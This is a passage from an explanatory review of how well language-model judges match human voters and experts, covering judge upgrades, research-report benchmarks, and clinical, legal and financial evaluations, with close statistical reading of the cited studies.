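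The systems being ranked probably explain some of this difference. Gao and colleagues recalculated tau using only pairs of systems with similar Arena ratings, and it fell sharply for almost every judge. With GPT-4o as the judge on the AlpacaEval questions, tau was 25 points lower for pairs about 40 rating points apart. On the usual rating scale, a 40-point gap means the higher-rated system wins about 56% of the time. Han and Kim chose the systems with the most battles, and voters showed no clear preference in 10 of the 33 pairs.

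Chatbot Arena's human ranking also drew on more than 1.5 million votes, whereas Han and Kim had about 120 per pair of systems. Han and Kim's voters judged the same answers that the language models read, which is an advantage, but the smaller number of votes leaves more chance error in their ranking. Some of the reversed pairs may therefore be errors in the human ranking.

The verdict format and the choice of questions also affect how closely a judge's rankings match Chatbot Arena's. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge on AlpacaEval, the rank correlation was 0.90 when it had to pick a winner and 0.50 when it could choose among five verdicts, from much worse to much better. Qwen-2.5-72B reached 0.84 on Arena-Hard and 0.49 on AlpacaEval. With a limited number of verdicts, Gao and colleagues got better rankings by spreading them over more questions than by making more comparisons per question.

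Two other studies mark the extremes of agreement with human rankings. *Evaluating Alignment and Vulnerabilities in LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) used a simple grading task on which human raters agreed closely. A program that only checked whether an answer contained the expected words ranked the systems about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did, though it agreed with humans much less often on individual answers. On marketing ideas, where taste matters more, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that changing the judge often reordered the models. The judges' rank correlations with human panels were typically 0.35 or lower.

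Training on votes can produce a much closer match. The training data for Arena's reward model ended in April 2026. For models released after that, scores based on the reward model had a rank correlation above 0.98 with scores from live votes. When two models were more than 10 rating points apart, it picked the higher-rated one more than 90% of the time. Models within 5 points of each other were too close for the votes to separate. Arena reported these results for its own product, and they measure how well the reward model predicts Arena's voters, whose tastes shift over time, not whether it would choose the more accurate of two long reports.

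### When a new model replaces the judge

Companies retire models and release new ones, so a team that tracks its systems over several years will probably have to change judges. If a system's score then changes, the new judge may be the cause.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested two ways of upgrading the judge on the same candidate answers. One used four sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other used four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 series. The table shows how often the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges matched the human labels.

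| Test set | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, pairs built to mislead a judge | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| PandaLM, general questions | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict, technical answers scored on three levels | 59.5% | 53.0% |

A judge almost 20 times as large was much better on the misleading pairs, a little better at matching Arena votes, and no better on the other two sets. Its lower score on Judge's Verdict could be due to chance, since that set has only 200 items.

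The team also tested each step between neighbouring versions on the three pairwise sets, for a total of 18 tests. After correction for the number of tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters made a clear difference, on both LLMBar and Arena votes. No MiniMax release was clearly better than the one before it. When the comparison included two models from other companies, three different judges came first across the four sets.

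Upgrading the judge model reduced position bias but did not remove it. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 judge and 11.7% to 14.7% of those from the MiniMax judges. The 14.7% figure was for M2.7, the newest release.

Two equally accurate judges aren't necessarily interchangeable. If each is right on 70% of pairs, they can disagree on up to 60% of them by making their mistakes on different pairs. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy but not the resulting rankings of systems. In Han and Kim's results, replacing Haiku 4.5 with the larger Opus 5.5 would have increased the number of pairs of systems placed in the opposite order from the voters' ranking from two to six.

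*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes changes that a team can correct from those it can't. Suppose the old judge gave three reports scores of 6, 7 and 8:

| New judge's scores | What changed | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7 | The new judge is one point harsher | Add a point to the new scores |
| 7, 6, 8 | Two reports have swapped places | Score the old reports again with the new judge |
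| 7, 7, 7 | The new judge can't tell the reports apart | Don't use it for this task |

A newer judge may be harsher or more lenient than the old one, so a team can't infer from its release date which way to adjust. *Version Shift* recommends having the new judge score a fixed set of answers from the same field before it grades anything that matters. The old judge should score that set twice, because two reports with nearly equal scores can change order on a rerun even when the judge stays the same.

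## Comparisons with experts on research reports and scholarly answers

A website visitor can say which of two reports about buses is easier to read, but deciding which gives better advice takes much longer and requires knowledge of fleets and power grids. Several teams have therefore compared language-model judges with researchers who read long answers in or near their own field.

### What there is to check

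*Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that search for sources and write reports. According to the survey, evaluators of such reports look for accurate facts, citations that support the claims, a coherent structure and coverage of the key points. A judge that assesses each section separately would miss contradictions between sections, such as a winter range of 200 kilometres in one section of a bus report and planned routes of 250 kilometres in another.

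In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level experts checked claims in research reports on topics they had published on. They were right on only 60.8% of the claims in a hidden test set, so a judge that disagrees with an expert about a fact isn't necessarily wrong.

Early comparisons used much shorter answers. In 2023, Xu, Song, Iyyer and Choi compared automatic measures with experts' preferences in seven fields. In 2025, Xian, Fan and colleagues had people rate 2,079 paragraph-length answers from seven older models for correctness and informativeness (*An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*). The table averages their published correlations with human ratings across the seven models.

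| Questions | Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | GPT-4o, general instruction | GPT-4o, detailed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous factual questions | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Open-ended questions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Factual questions from Wikipedia | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The judge was most useful on open-ended questions, where a good answer may share few words with a reference text. On the Wikipedia questions, counting shared words worked slightly better than the judge. The paper's conclusion that judges have a length bias contradicts its introduction but fits the data better, because judges rarely gave long answers low scores, while people sometimes did.

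### Six collections of long texts

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* presents LongJudgeBench, a test collection of 1,944 items with human judgments. The items come from two sets of research reports and one set each of scientific surveys, creative writing, medical reviews and worked solutions to problems. The team tested eight judges based on seven models, counting Qwen3-32B twice because it ran both with and without extended reasoning. The models include GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6 but no Claude or Gemini model.

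To measure accuracy, the team converted most scores and rankings into pairwise preferences. If the experts gave two reports 80 and 70, a judge that gave them 8 and 7 is correct, while one that gave both an 8 is wrong. A tie counts as correct only when the experts' scores also tie.

The paper compares its results with a chance level of 50%, which is too high when ties are possible. If experts call ties on 20% of pairs, a judge that picks A or B at random will be right on half of the other 80%, or 40% overall. A judge that picks at random among A, B and tie will be right a third of the time. The 50% level is suitable for the creative writing, where the experts always chose a winner, and for the worked solutions, which are either correct or incorrect.

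The next table gives the average accuracy of the eight judges with no aids, with a rubric, with a reference answer or source, and with both.

| Task | Alone | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions: is the result correct? | 55% | 55% | 82% | 78% |
| Research reports, plain text | 55% | 71% | 63% | 70% |
| Scientific surveys: structure | 55% | 62% | 61% | 49% |
| Scientific surveys: content | 58% | 49% | 54% | 53% |
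| Creative writing | 58% | 58% | – | – |
| Medical reviews: insight | 52% | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| Research reports, formatted documents | 42% | 48% | 42% | 47% |

The best combination, Qwen3-Max with references, averaged 67% across the tasks. Extended reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's average when the model had no rubric or reference, although it helped on the formatted reports and the creative writing.

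### Where rubrics and references helped

References helped most with the worked solutions, where the judge decides whether a result matches the known answer given in the reference. The bus reports have no known answer for a reference to give.

The rubric raised accuracy on plain-text research reports by 16 percentage points, but much of that gain probably comes from how the judges' ties matched the experts', and less from putting the reports in a better order. If there were no ties, Kendall's tau would equal twice the accuracy minus one, so the gain would raise tau by 0.32. The average tau rose by only 0.05, from 0.28 to 0.33. Spearman's rank correlation rose somewhat more, from 0.37 to 0.49.

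For survey content, the rubric lowered the average from 58% to 49%. GPT-5.2's figure fell from 33% to 20%, and its rank correlation with the experts fell from −0.07 to −0.34. Ties can't explain a negative correlation, which means that the model tended to rank the surveys in the opposite order to the experts.

Adding a rubric to a reference could also lower accuracy. Qwen3-Max judged survey structure correctly 82% of the time with a reference alone and 50% with both. The four surveys on each topic total about 115,000 tokens, not counting the rest of the prompt. A prompt that exceeds the model's limit counts as a wrong verdict, so overlong prompts may explain some of the drop.

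Length alone doesn't explain which texts were hard to judge. For four of the stronger judges, accuracy generally fell with length on the formatted reports, the surveys and the worked solutions. On the plain-text reports it peaked in the second-shortest quarter, and some judges did better on longer pieces of creative writing.

In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The report spent about 12,000 tokens on software and general methods, with only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. Some of the gap may arise because the judge is lenient in general, but it clearly gave the report credit for material that didn't answer the question.

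Position bias also persists in longer texts. On creative writing averaging 3,500 tokens per text, Kimi-K2.6 picked the same position in both orders for 10.6% of pairs, and GPT-4o-mini for 78.7%. On the medical reviews, the rate ranged from 21% to 56%.

The human labels also have limits. Raters of the formatted reports looked at structure, presentation and bias, but did not check every fact. For the medical reviews, eight graduate students compared each pair on a five-step scale, and any average score off the midpoint counted as a preference. If seven students called a pair a tie and one slightly preferred B, the label was B, and a judge that called it a tie would be marked wrong despite agreeing with seven of the eight.

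### Five experts and 600 pairs of reports

Hwang and colleagues examined one benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, more closely. It contains computer science questions, and its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each report four scores. Answer recall is the share of necessary points that the report covers, and answer relevance is the share of its paragraphs that address the question. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims, and citation recall is the share of claims fully supported by their citations. The overall score is the average of the four.

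Five annotators, four of them with doctorates, ranked reports from six systems on 200 questions. Two annotators ranked three reports for each question, which gave 600 pairs of reports with two expert verdicts each. The team counted the judge's scores for two reports as a tie if they were within a threshold of each other, and chose the threshold so that the judge tied about as often as the experts.

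The two experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs, and the judge's overall score agreed with an expert on 51.6%. On pairs where the experts agreed, the judge matched them 62.4% of the time. Tau was 0.40 for the ranking of systems and 0.25 for single questions. Other judge models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, gave similar results, with agreement between 51.5% and 57.1%.

Much of the disagreement about how to rank the systems concerned Elicit, a commercial research assistant that the experts ranked fifth and the judge second. Leaving Elicit out raised tau from 0.40 to 0.70. The team had converted all reports to one format, which may have made Elicit's harder to follow.

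### How ties move 55% to 83%

The figure of 55.0% counts a pair as a disagreement when one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner. According to the paper, giving half credit for such pairs raises agreement to 82.9%. That can't be right as described, because even if all of the remaining 45% of pairs were of this kind, half credit would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%.

Two other rules would produce 82.9%:

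| Pairs where only one expert called a tie | Share of such pairs | Pairs where experts chose opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Count as full agreement | 27.9% | 17.1% |
| Leave out | 33.7% | 11.3% |

Under either rule, the experts directly contradicted each other on only 11% to 17% of pairs. Most of their disagreements were about whether a difference was large enough to matter. Judging by the 55% figure alone would greatly overstate the problem for someone choosing between two reports.

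Agreement also depended on which systems the team included:

| Systems compared | Two experts agree | Judge and expert agree |
|---|---|---|
| Two of very different quality | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| Three of very different quality | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| The best three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| The best two | 55.3% | 43.4% |

The same judge's agreement with experts can therefore look higher or lower than the experts' agreement with each other, depending on the comparison. It was lowest among the leading systems, which people usually most want to tell apart.

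### Does a judge resemble a less specialised expert?

Hwang and colleagues also ran two smaller tests that varied the annotators' expertise. In the "near-expert" test, four annotators each chose five existing questions in or close to their field. In the "deep-expert" test, all five annotators each wrote five questions about subjects they knew intimately. The judge agreed with the near-experts on 65.0% of 60 pairs and with the deep experts on 57.3% of 75 pairs. The paper concludes that a judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert.

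The difference is 7.7 points (39 matches out of 60 against 43 out of 75). Even if all pairs were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −9 to +24 points, so sampling error could easily explain the difference. The real uncertainty is larger because three pairs come from each question and only a few people judged them.

The deep-expert test also had different questions, an additional annotator and a different system in place of Elicit. When experts rated answer relevance directly, the judge agreed more often with the deep experts (54.7%) than with the near-experts (43.3%).

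A follow-up gives better evidence that expertise affects how people respond to a judge. The team showed annotators 151 cases where they had disagreed with the judge about relevance, with the judge's reasons where available. Near-experts switched to the judge's view more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. This suggests that near-experts are easier to persuade, but it doesn't show whose unprompted opinions the judge matches better.

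Some validation results may also be too high because the judge's reasoning persuaded the raters. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) showed five people with research experience a judge's scores and reasoning on ten research reports and asked them to mark each score as reasonable or unreasonable. They called 97.5% of the scores reasonable, though they might have given different scores themselves. Experts who compare reports without seeing the judge's verdict agree with it far less often.

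### Preferences and separate qualities

An expert's overall preference is a poor test of whether a judge measures one particular quality. In the near-expert test, the judge's scores for answer recall matched the experts' overall preferences on only 25.0% of pairs. Agreement rose to 58.3% when the scores were compared with the same experts' ratings of how well each report covered what they expected. In the deep-expert test, it rose from 25.3% to 60.0%.

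Comparing the judge's citation checks with the experts' requires both to look at the same claims. At first the experts chose their own claims, so Hwang and colleagues had 15 other researchers check 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. These researchers agreed with the judge on 69% of decisions about whether a claim had full support and on 75% of decisions about whether a citation supported its claim. When they disagreed about full support, the judge was more lenient 85% of the time. A report with weak sources might therefore get a better citation score than it deserves.

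### ResearchQA and the 84% ceiling

Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) built the questions and rubrics in *RESEARCHQA* from published survey articles in 75 fields. To test their judges, they recruited 31 people at PhD level from eight fields, about half of them in natural language processing. These annotators compared answers from two systems that retrieve papers before writing.

Two humans agreed 84% of the time. A judge asked only to pick the better answer, with each pair shown in both orders, matched the humans' most common verdict about 71% of the time. Adding a rubric raised this to 74%.

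The combined method gives an answer 4 points each time the judge prefers it, for a maximum of 8 over the two orders. It then adds 0 to 4 points for each rubric item, depending on how well the answer covers it. Suppose the judge prefers the whole-fleet bus report to the phased report in both orders, but on eight rubric items the whole-fleet report gets 15 points and the phased report gets 25. The totals are 23 and 25, so the phased report wins.

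The rubric narrowed the gap to human agreement by about a quarter, from 12.7 points to 9.6. One limit was that the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was more lenient than the experts. It rated 26.0% of rubric items as completely covered, compared with 12.3% for the experts.

The 84% figure may not apply to other research questions, because Yifei and colleagues had a language model remove questions on which experts' ratings were likely to vary. The model might have removed, for example, a question about whether a town should replace its buses.

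### Researchers' votes on scientific answers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the voting format of Chatbot Arena to collect 20,832 votes from researchers on answers to scientific questions. Each answer cited papers. When a second expert with a similar background judged the same pair of answers, the two experts agreed 82% of the time.

Model judges matched the experts' votes much less often than a second expert did, so disagreement between experts can't explain most of the judges' shortfall. On 2,000 votes without ties, where chance is 50%, the best judge, OpenAI's o3, scored 65.1% and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 57.5%.

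Researchers also appear to treat citations differently from ordinary users. They tended to prefer answers whose citations supported the text and to mark down answers with irrelevant or contradictory ones. On Search Arena, a similar site for a general audience, both kinds of citation made an answer more popular by about the same amount. A judge that matches the public's votes could therefore reward citations that an expert would reject. A language model decided which citations were supportive, so errors in its labels could affect this comparison.

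### Literature reviews by people and by AI

*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same format to collect about 3,000 expert judgments on reviews of AI research, some drafted by AI systems and others by human experts. Each annotator had experience writing AI papers and judged topics within their own area. Qwen3-235B then judged 500 of the comparisons.

| Criterion | Judge and expert | Two experts | Two judge models |
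|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 58.6% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| Support for claims | 55.4% | 55.6% | 74.7% |
| Structure | 59.8% | 63.9% | 74.7% |
| Suggestions for research | 62.0% | 55.6% | 73.9% |
| Overall usefulness | 60.6% | 86.1% | 74.7% |

All the figures for two experts are multiples of 1/36, so they probably come from about 36 comparisons. If so, chance could easily explain the difference between 55.6% and 63.9%, but not the one between 55.6% and 86.1%.

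The paper takes the high agreement between judge models as a sign of shared biases. Some of that agreement may come from the format. The judges had to pick A or B, whereas the experts could also call a tie or reject both drafts, so two experts had more ways to disagree. A judge also gets half credit whenever the expert picked no winner, which pulls its accuracy towards 50%.

The judge's largest error was ranking the human drafts eighth out of ten, when experts ranked them first overall. In the experts' decisive comparisons, AI systems beat the human drafts only 23% of the time. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.467 between the judge and the experts, but its published ratings give about 0.64. Without the human drafts, the same ratings give 0.97, because the judge and the experts disagree on the order of only two of the 36 pairs of AI systems.

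A council that uses this judge to compare a consultant's report with an AI report should therefore distrust the result. The judge did well at ranking AI systems over many questions, even though its individual verdicts often differed from the experts'.

### How far expert disagreement limits a judge

When experts disagree, no judge can match all of them, but one that sides with the majority can agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other. By the calculation used earlier for website votes, if 90% of experts prefer the more popular answer on every question, two experts agree 82% of the time and the best judge agrees with an expert 90% of the time.

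The limit is lower if experts are unanimous on some questions and evenly split on the rest. If they are unanimous on 64% of questions and evenly split on 36%, two experts again agree on 64% + 18% = 82%. The best judge also gets 82%, because on the split questions any choice matches only half of the experts. For two-way choices, the limit always lies between these extremes.

| Study | Two experts agree | Highest possible match with one expert | Judge's result |
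|---|---|---|---|
| *The Alien Space of Science* | 58% | 58–70% | 68% |
| *SciArena* | 82% | 82–90% | 65% |
| *RESEARCHQA* | 84% | 84–91% | 71–74% |

These comparisons are rough because the studies treat ties differently and *RESEARCHQA* compares its judge with the most common human verdict, which is easier to match than a single expert's.

The first row comes from *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), in which people compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports using the same criteria as a GPT-5.5 judge. Five participants judged each pair, and each participant saw only one pair, for a total of 50 judgments. The judge came close to the highest achievable score, but the sample was small, and the confidence interval for the judge's score was 54% to 80%. In the other two studies, the judges fell well short of the highest achievable score.

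### Inconsistency and different priorities

Experts can disagree because they are inconsistent or because they want different things, and repeating a comparison helps to separate the two. In *SciArena*, experts who judged the same pair again after at least two weeks gave the same verdict 94% of the time. Two different experts disagreed on 18% of pairs. Two experts with identical tastes should agree about as often as one expert does with themselves, so inconsistency would account for roughly 6 of those 18 percentage points and lasting differences in taste for the other 12. Inconsistency would account for more if some experts remembered their first verdict.

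Hwang and colleagues compared each annotator's preferences with that person's own ratings of four qualities of a report, and found that annotators had different priorities. One annotator's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's followed relevance and whether the citations supported the claims. These two could rate all four qualities identically and still prefer different reports. More annotators would give a more precise average of these priorities, but the average might not describe any particular reader.

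Raters agree more easily when a criterion depends less on taste. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five model judges with three people on questions about culture. On a criterion that raters could largely verify, the judges agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other. On two subjective criteria, with the same judges, people and answers, the figures were 58% and 66%. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found a similar pattern among law examiners, who graded as consistently as model judges did when the rubric determined the mark.

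## Comparisons with experts in medicine, law and other professions

Tests comparing language-model judges with professionals seem to contradict each other. The models ranked clinical systems quite differently from the way physicians did, but in law and finance they agreed with professionals about as well as the professionals agreed among themselves.

### Physicians compare four clinical systems

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors asked OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for clinical questions, in one week of June 2026. The questions included what size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a mass and whether oral fluconazole is safe in pregnancy. OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered them.

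The team recruited 149 practising US physicians, who made 1,156 comparisons between answers to questions from their own specialties without knowing which system had written each answer. For each pair, the physicians rated which answer was better on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, using a five-point scale with "about equal" in the middle.

Physicians ranked OpenEvidence first and GPT-5.5 last on all five dimensions. On accuracy, the win rate minus the loss rate was 24.7 percentage points for OpenEvidence, −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5.

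The three general models then judged the same pairs, with the names hidden and the order random. The table gives their average Kendall's tau with the physicians across the five dimensions.

| Judge | Average tau | Pairs of systems in the opposite order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 11 |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 18 |

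Four systems form only six pairs, or 30 across the five dimensions. The last column is calculated from the averages, assuming no ties in the rankings. Each additional reversed pair lowers the average tau by 0.067, so Gemini and Claude differ by only three reversed pairs.

The paper reports that judges generally agreed with physicians on the best system, OpenEvidence, and differed on the rest. But a judge that always put OpenEvidence first would reverse at most three of the six pairs on each dimension, or 15 of 30 across all five. GPT-5.5 and the combined judges each reversed more than 15, so each must have placed another system above OpenEvidence on at least one dimension. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, particularly on accuracy and clinical utility. This lowered its agreement with physicians more than the same bias would have lowered another judge's, because physicians had ranked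 GPT-5.5's answers last.

Some reversals may be due to chance in the physicians' own ranking. Claude finished 0.6 points above Gemini on accuracy, but when physicians compared the two directly, they preferred Gemini slightly more often (28.5% against 26.4%).

### How far to trust the physicians' ranking

Two physicians who saw the same pair of answers often disagreed. Their weighted kappa was 0.23 to 0.38 on four dimensions and only 0.09 on verifiability. The paper also reports raw agreement of 74% to 77%, but that figure counts ratings one step apart as agreement. Two people choosing at random among the five options would agree 52% of the time under that rule.

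The median rating took 127 seconds, including reading both answers and making five choices. Clinical answers are much shorter than research reports, but two minutes leaves little time to check a source.

Averaging over hundreds of comparisons removes much of this noise from the ranking. Feng, Patel and colleagues compared the judges' rankings with physicians' rankings, so their results don't show whether a judge and a physician would agree on a single pair less often than two physicians would.

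They also describe the judges as overconfident because they reported larger gaps between systems than the physicians did. The instructions may explain part of this difference. Physicians called Claude's and Gemini's answers about equally accurate in 45% of comparisons, while the judges' instructions were to reserve ties for answers they couldn't tell apart. Random disagreement among physicians also shrinks the gaps in their average ratings. The judges ran with minimal reasoning and might have ranked the systems differently with more.

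OpenEvidence's tool came first, but the company supplied the questions, helped to plan the data collection, sent the surveys and paid the respondents. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. The researchers have no affiliation with the company, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The tool also led on accuracy among physicians without an OpenEvidence account, by 22.6 points, compared with 33.8 among account holders. On 187 questions from another source, it led by 14.1 points.

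Answer length may also have affected the ranking. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. Its accuracy result was −23.2 points in those comparisons and +2.1 when its answer was longer. A judge that gave length less weight than physicians did would therefore have ranked GPT-5.5 higher than they did, even without favouring its own writing.

### Single criteria in law and finance

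*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,100 tasks in law and finance. Its rubrics were written by 182 professionals and have 10 to 30 criteria per task. Every criterion is a yes/no statement with a weight from −10 to 10. A negative weight penalises a fault, such as discussing a section of the tax code that doesn't apply.

Two experts and three language-model judges checked answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks against every criterion. At the benchmark's average of about 18 criteria per task, each grader would have made roughly 3,500 decisions. The kappa between the two experts was 0.589. The judges' average kappa with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

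The rules for writing criteria made high agreement more likely. Each criterion had to cover one point, contain all the information needed to check it, and be objective enough for most readers to give the same answer. Another expert then reviewed the rubrics and accepted 93.9% of the criteria.

### HealthBench and its successors

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies the same method to 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote its criteria, and GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets them. OpenAI measured agreement between raters with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" is twice the number of criteria that both raters marked as met, divided by the total number of "met" marks they gave. The score for "not met" is calculated the same way.

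Macro-F1 can be converted to kappa. If both raters mark a share p of the criteria as met and disagree on a share e, then

macro-F1 = 1 − e / (4p(1 − p)) and kappa = 1 − e / (2p(1 − p)).

Kappa therefore equals 2 × macro-F1 − 1 when both raters mark the same number of criteria as met, and is slightly higher when they don't.

OpenAI reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 between GPT-4.1 and physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 of the graded items and got 0.707. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, also reports agreement between physicians. The next table gives these results as kappa, with converted values marked "about".

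| Material | Judge and expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| PRBench, GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.589 |
| HealthBench, GPT-4.1 | about 0.42 | – |
| 52 HealthBench cases, checked for *JHealthBench-L* | about 0.33 to 0.35 | about 0.46 |
| Japanese adaptation, 911 criteria | – | 0.512 |

On the 52 cases, the judges agreed with physicians less than physicians agreed with each other, but so few cases leave room for chance.

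PRBench reports a macro-F1 of 0.813 and a kappa of 0.589 for the two experts, but under this conversion, that macro-F1 implies a kappa of at least 0.62. The two reported figures can't both be correct if they come from the same decisions and use the usual formulas. The two better judges are close to the experts either way, but they may be slightly below them rather than slightly above.

HealthBench's lower kappa may reflect its criteria rather than a worse judge. OpenAI checked the judge on 34 general criteria that many conversations share, whereas PRBench's criteria are specific to each task. It is probably easier to agree on whether an answer names a particular deadline than on whether it gives suitable advice about seeking emergency care. OpenAI's check also doesn't show how well the judge handles the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

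Judges also differ in how strict they are. In *MAM-AI* (2026), which tested five judges on 6,853 HealthBench decisions, physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. Some judges accepted too many criteria, whereas GPT-5's rate was nearly 19 percentage points lower than the physicians'.

Measured agreement also depends on which human standard is used. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median raw agreement of 83% between judges and experts across 13 studies. In one of those studies, a judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

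### Checking a criterion and choosing the better answer

*PRBench* and the physicians' comparisons measure different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. A rubric already contains an expert's judgement of what matters, so a judge with a rubric only has to check whether the answer meets its criteria. Without one, the judge must also decide which points matter and how much.

Two experts can agree on which criteria each report meets and still choose different reports, because they weight the criteria differently. Suppose two experts on the bus question both check whether a report covers the power grid and whether it gives sources for its costs. They agree that the phased report meets only the first criterion and the whole-fleet report only the second. One expert gives the grid 8 points and the sources 4, so she chooses the phased report. The other gives them 3 and 6, so he chooses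 the whole-fleet report.

*RubricBench* (2026) supports this explanation. It compared how well judges chose between two answers with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves and with one written by people. Judges did consistently worse with their own rubrics than with the human ones, and extra computation didn't close the gap. Deciding what to check was therefore a large part of the difficulty.

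People also seem to agree less on overall quality than on criteria. Kappa was 0.589 for the experts in *PRBench*, compared with 0.09 to 0.38 for the physicians. But the fields, the rating scales and the care taken differed too, so it is unclear how much of this gap is due to the format.

Good agreement on individual criteria doesn't guarantee the right choice between two answers either. If answer A meets 14 of 20 equally weighted criteria and answer B meets 11, a judge that gets a random 20% of its decisions wrong would give B the higher total about 18% of the time and call a tie about 12% of the time. That judge's kappa would be about 0.58, close to the figures in *PRBench*. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians agreed on about three quarters of the criteria, but their total scores for a case differed by an average of 0.235 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

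### When judges with rubrics still disagree

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave language-model judges the rubrics that physicians had used in published studies. Several sets of cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) or its teaching materials. The table shows how often two physicians agreed on a score, and how often the best of three leading models agreed with a physician.

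| Clinical task | Two physicians | Best judge and physician |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM Healer cases | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| NEJM case conferences | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Patient management cases | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

Choosing the best judge after seeing the results overstates how well language models match physicians. On the landmark cases, which have a 19-point rubric, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians on only 28% to 30% of responses. They gave average scores of 57% and 59%, while Gemini and the physicians both averaged 74%.

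No judge was consistently harsh or lenient. Claude, for example, scored the case conferences 17 points lower than physicians did and the emergency cases 4 points higher. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge separately on each criterion and cites a study in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria.

### The case for direct comparison

Feng, Patel and colleagues chose direct comparison because they believe a fixed rubric makes assumptions about what a good answer contains. They cite *JudgmentBench*, a study of legal work, for their claim that rubrics are substantially less accurate.

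In that study, 51 lawyers assessed outputs for 30 tasks, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the outputs at three levels of quality. The lawyers compared outputs directly on some tasks and scored them with an expert's rubric on others.

| | Direct comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
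| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The gap is much wider in the second row because the study combined about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels in each task. If each judgment is independently right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority is right only about 64% of the time.

The rubrics often failed to separate the levels. Outputs from two different levels received the same score on a single criterion about three quarters of the time.

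All eight language-model judges in the study also recovered the intended order more often by comparing outputs than by scoring them. GPT-5.4's ranking of the levels correlated more strongly with the lawyers' ranking when the model and the lawyers both compared outputs (0.375) than when both used rubrics (0.200). For GPT-5.4-mini, the correlations were 0.611 and 0.242. Giving a judge a rubric therefore doesn't always bring its overall ranking closer to that of experts. In this study, the lawyers' own rubric scores barely followed the intended order, so there was little order in them for the judges to match.

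The lawyers' preference for the better output largely disappeared when the weaker one was longer, which weakens the argument for comparison. By the study's estimate, about 66% of the preference above chance was associated with length. Without that part, the lawyers would have chosen the better output in 57% of the retested pairs. That is not far from the 54.2% for rubrics, though the two figures come from different sets of pairs.

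The intended order is also a debatable standard. It came from telling Claude to vary qualities such as depth, precision and nuance, while the rubrics had been written earlier to check the content of each task. Two outputs could differ in nuance and still deserve the same score for content. *JudgmentBench* warns against reading its results as an uncritical endorsement of comparison, because a rubric can show why an answer scored well. Its results support direct comparison for ranking similar legal documents more than they support a general claim about accuracy in medicine.

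### Errors that the rubric didn't foresee

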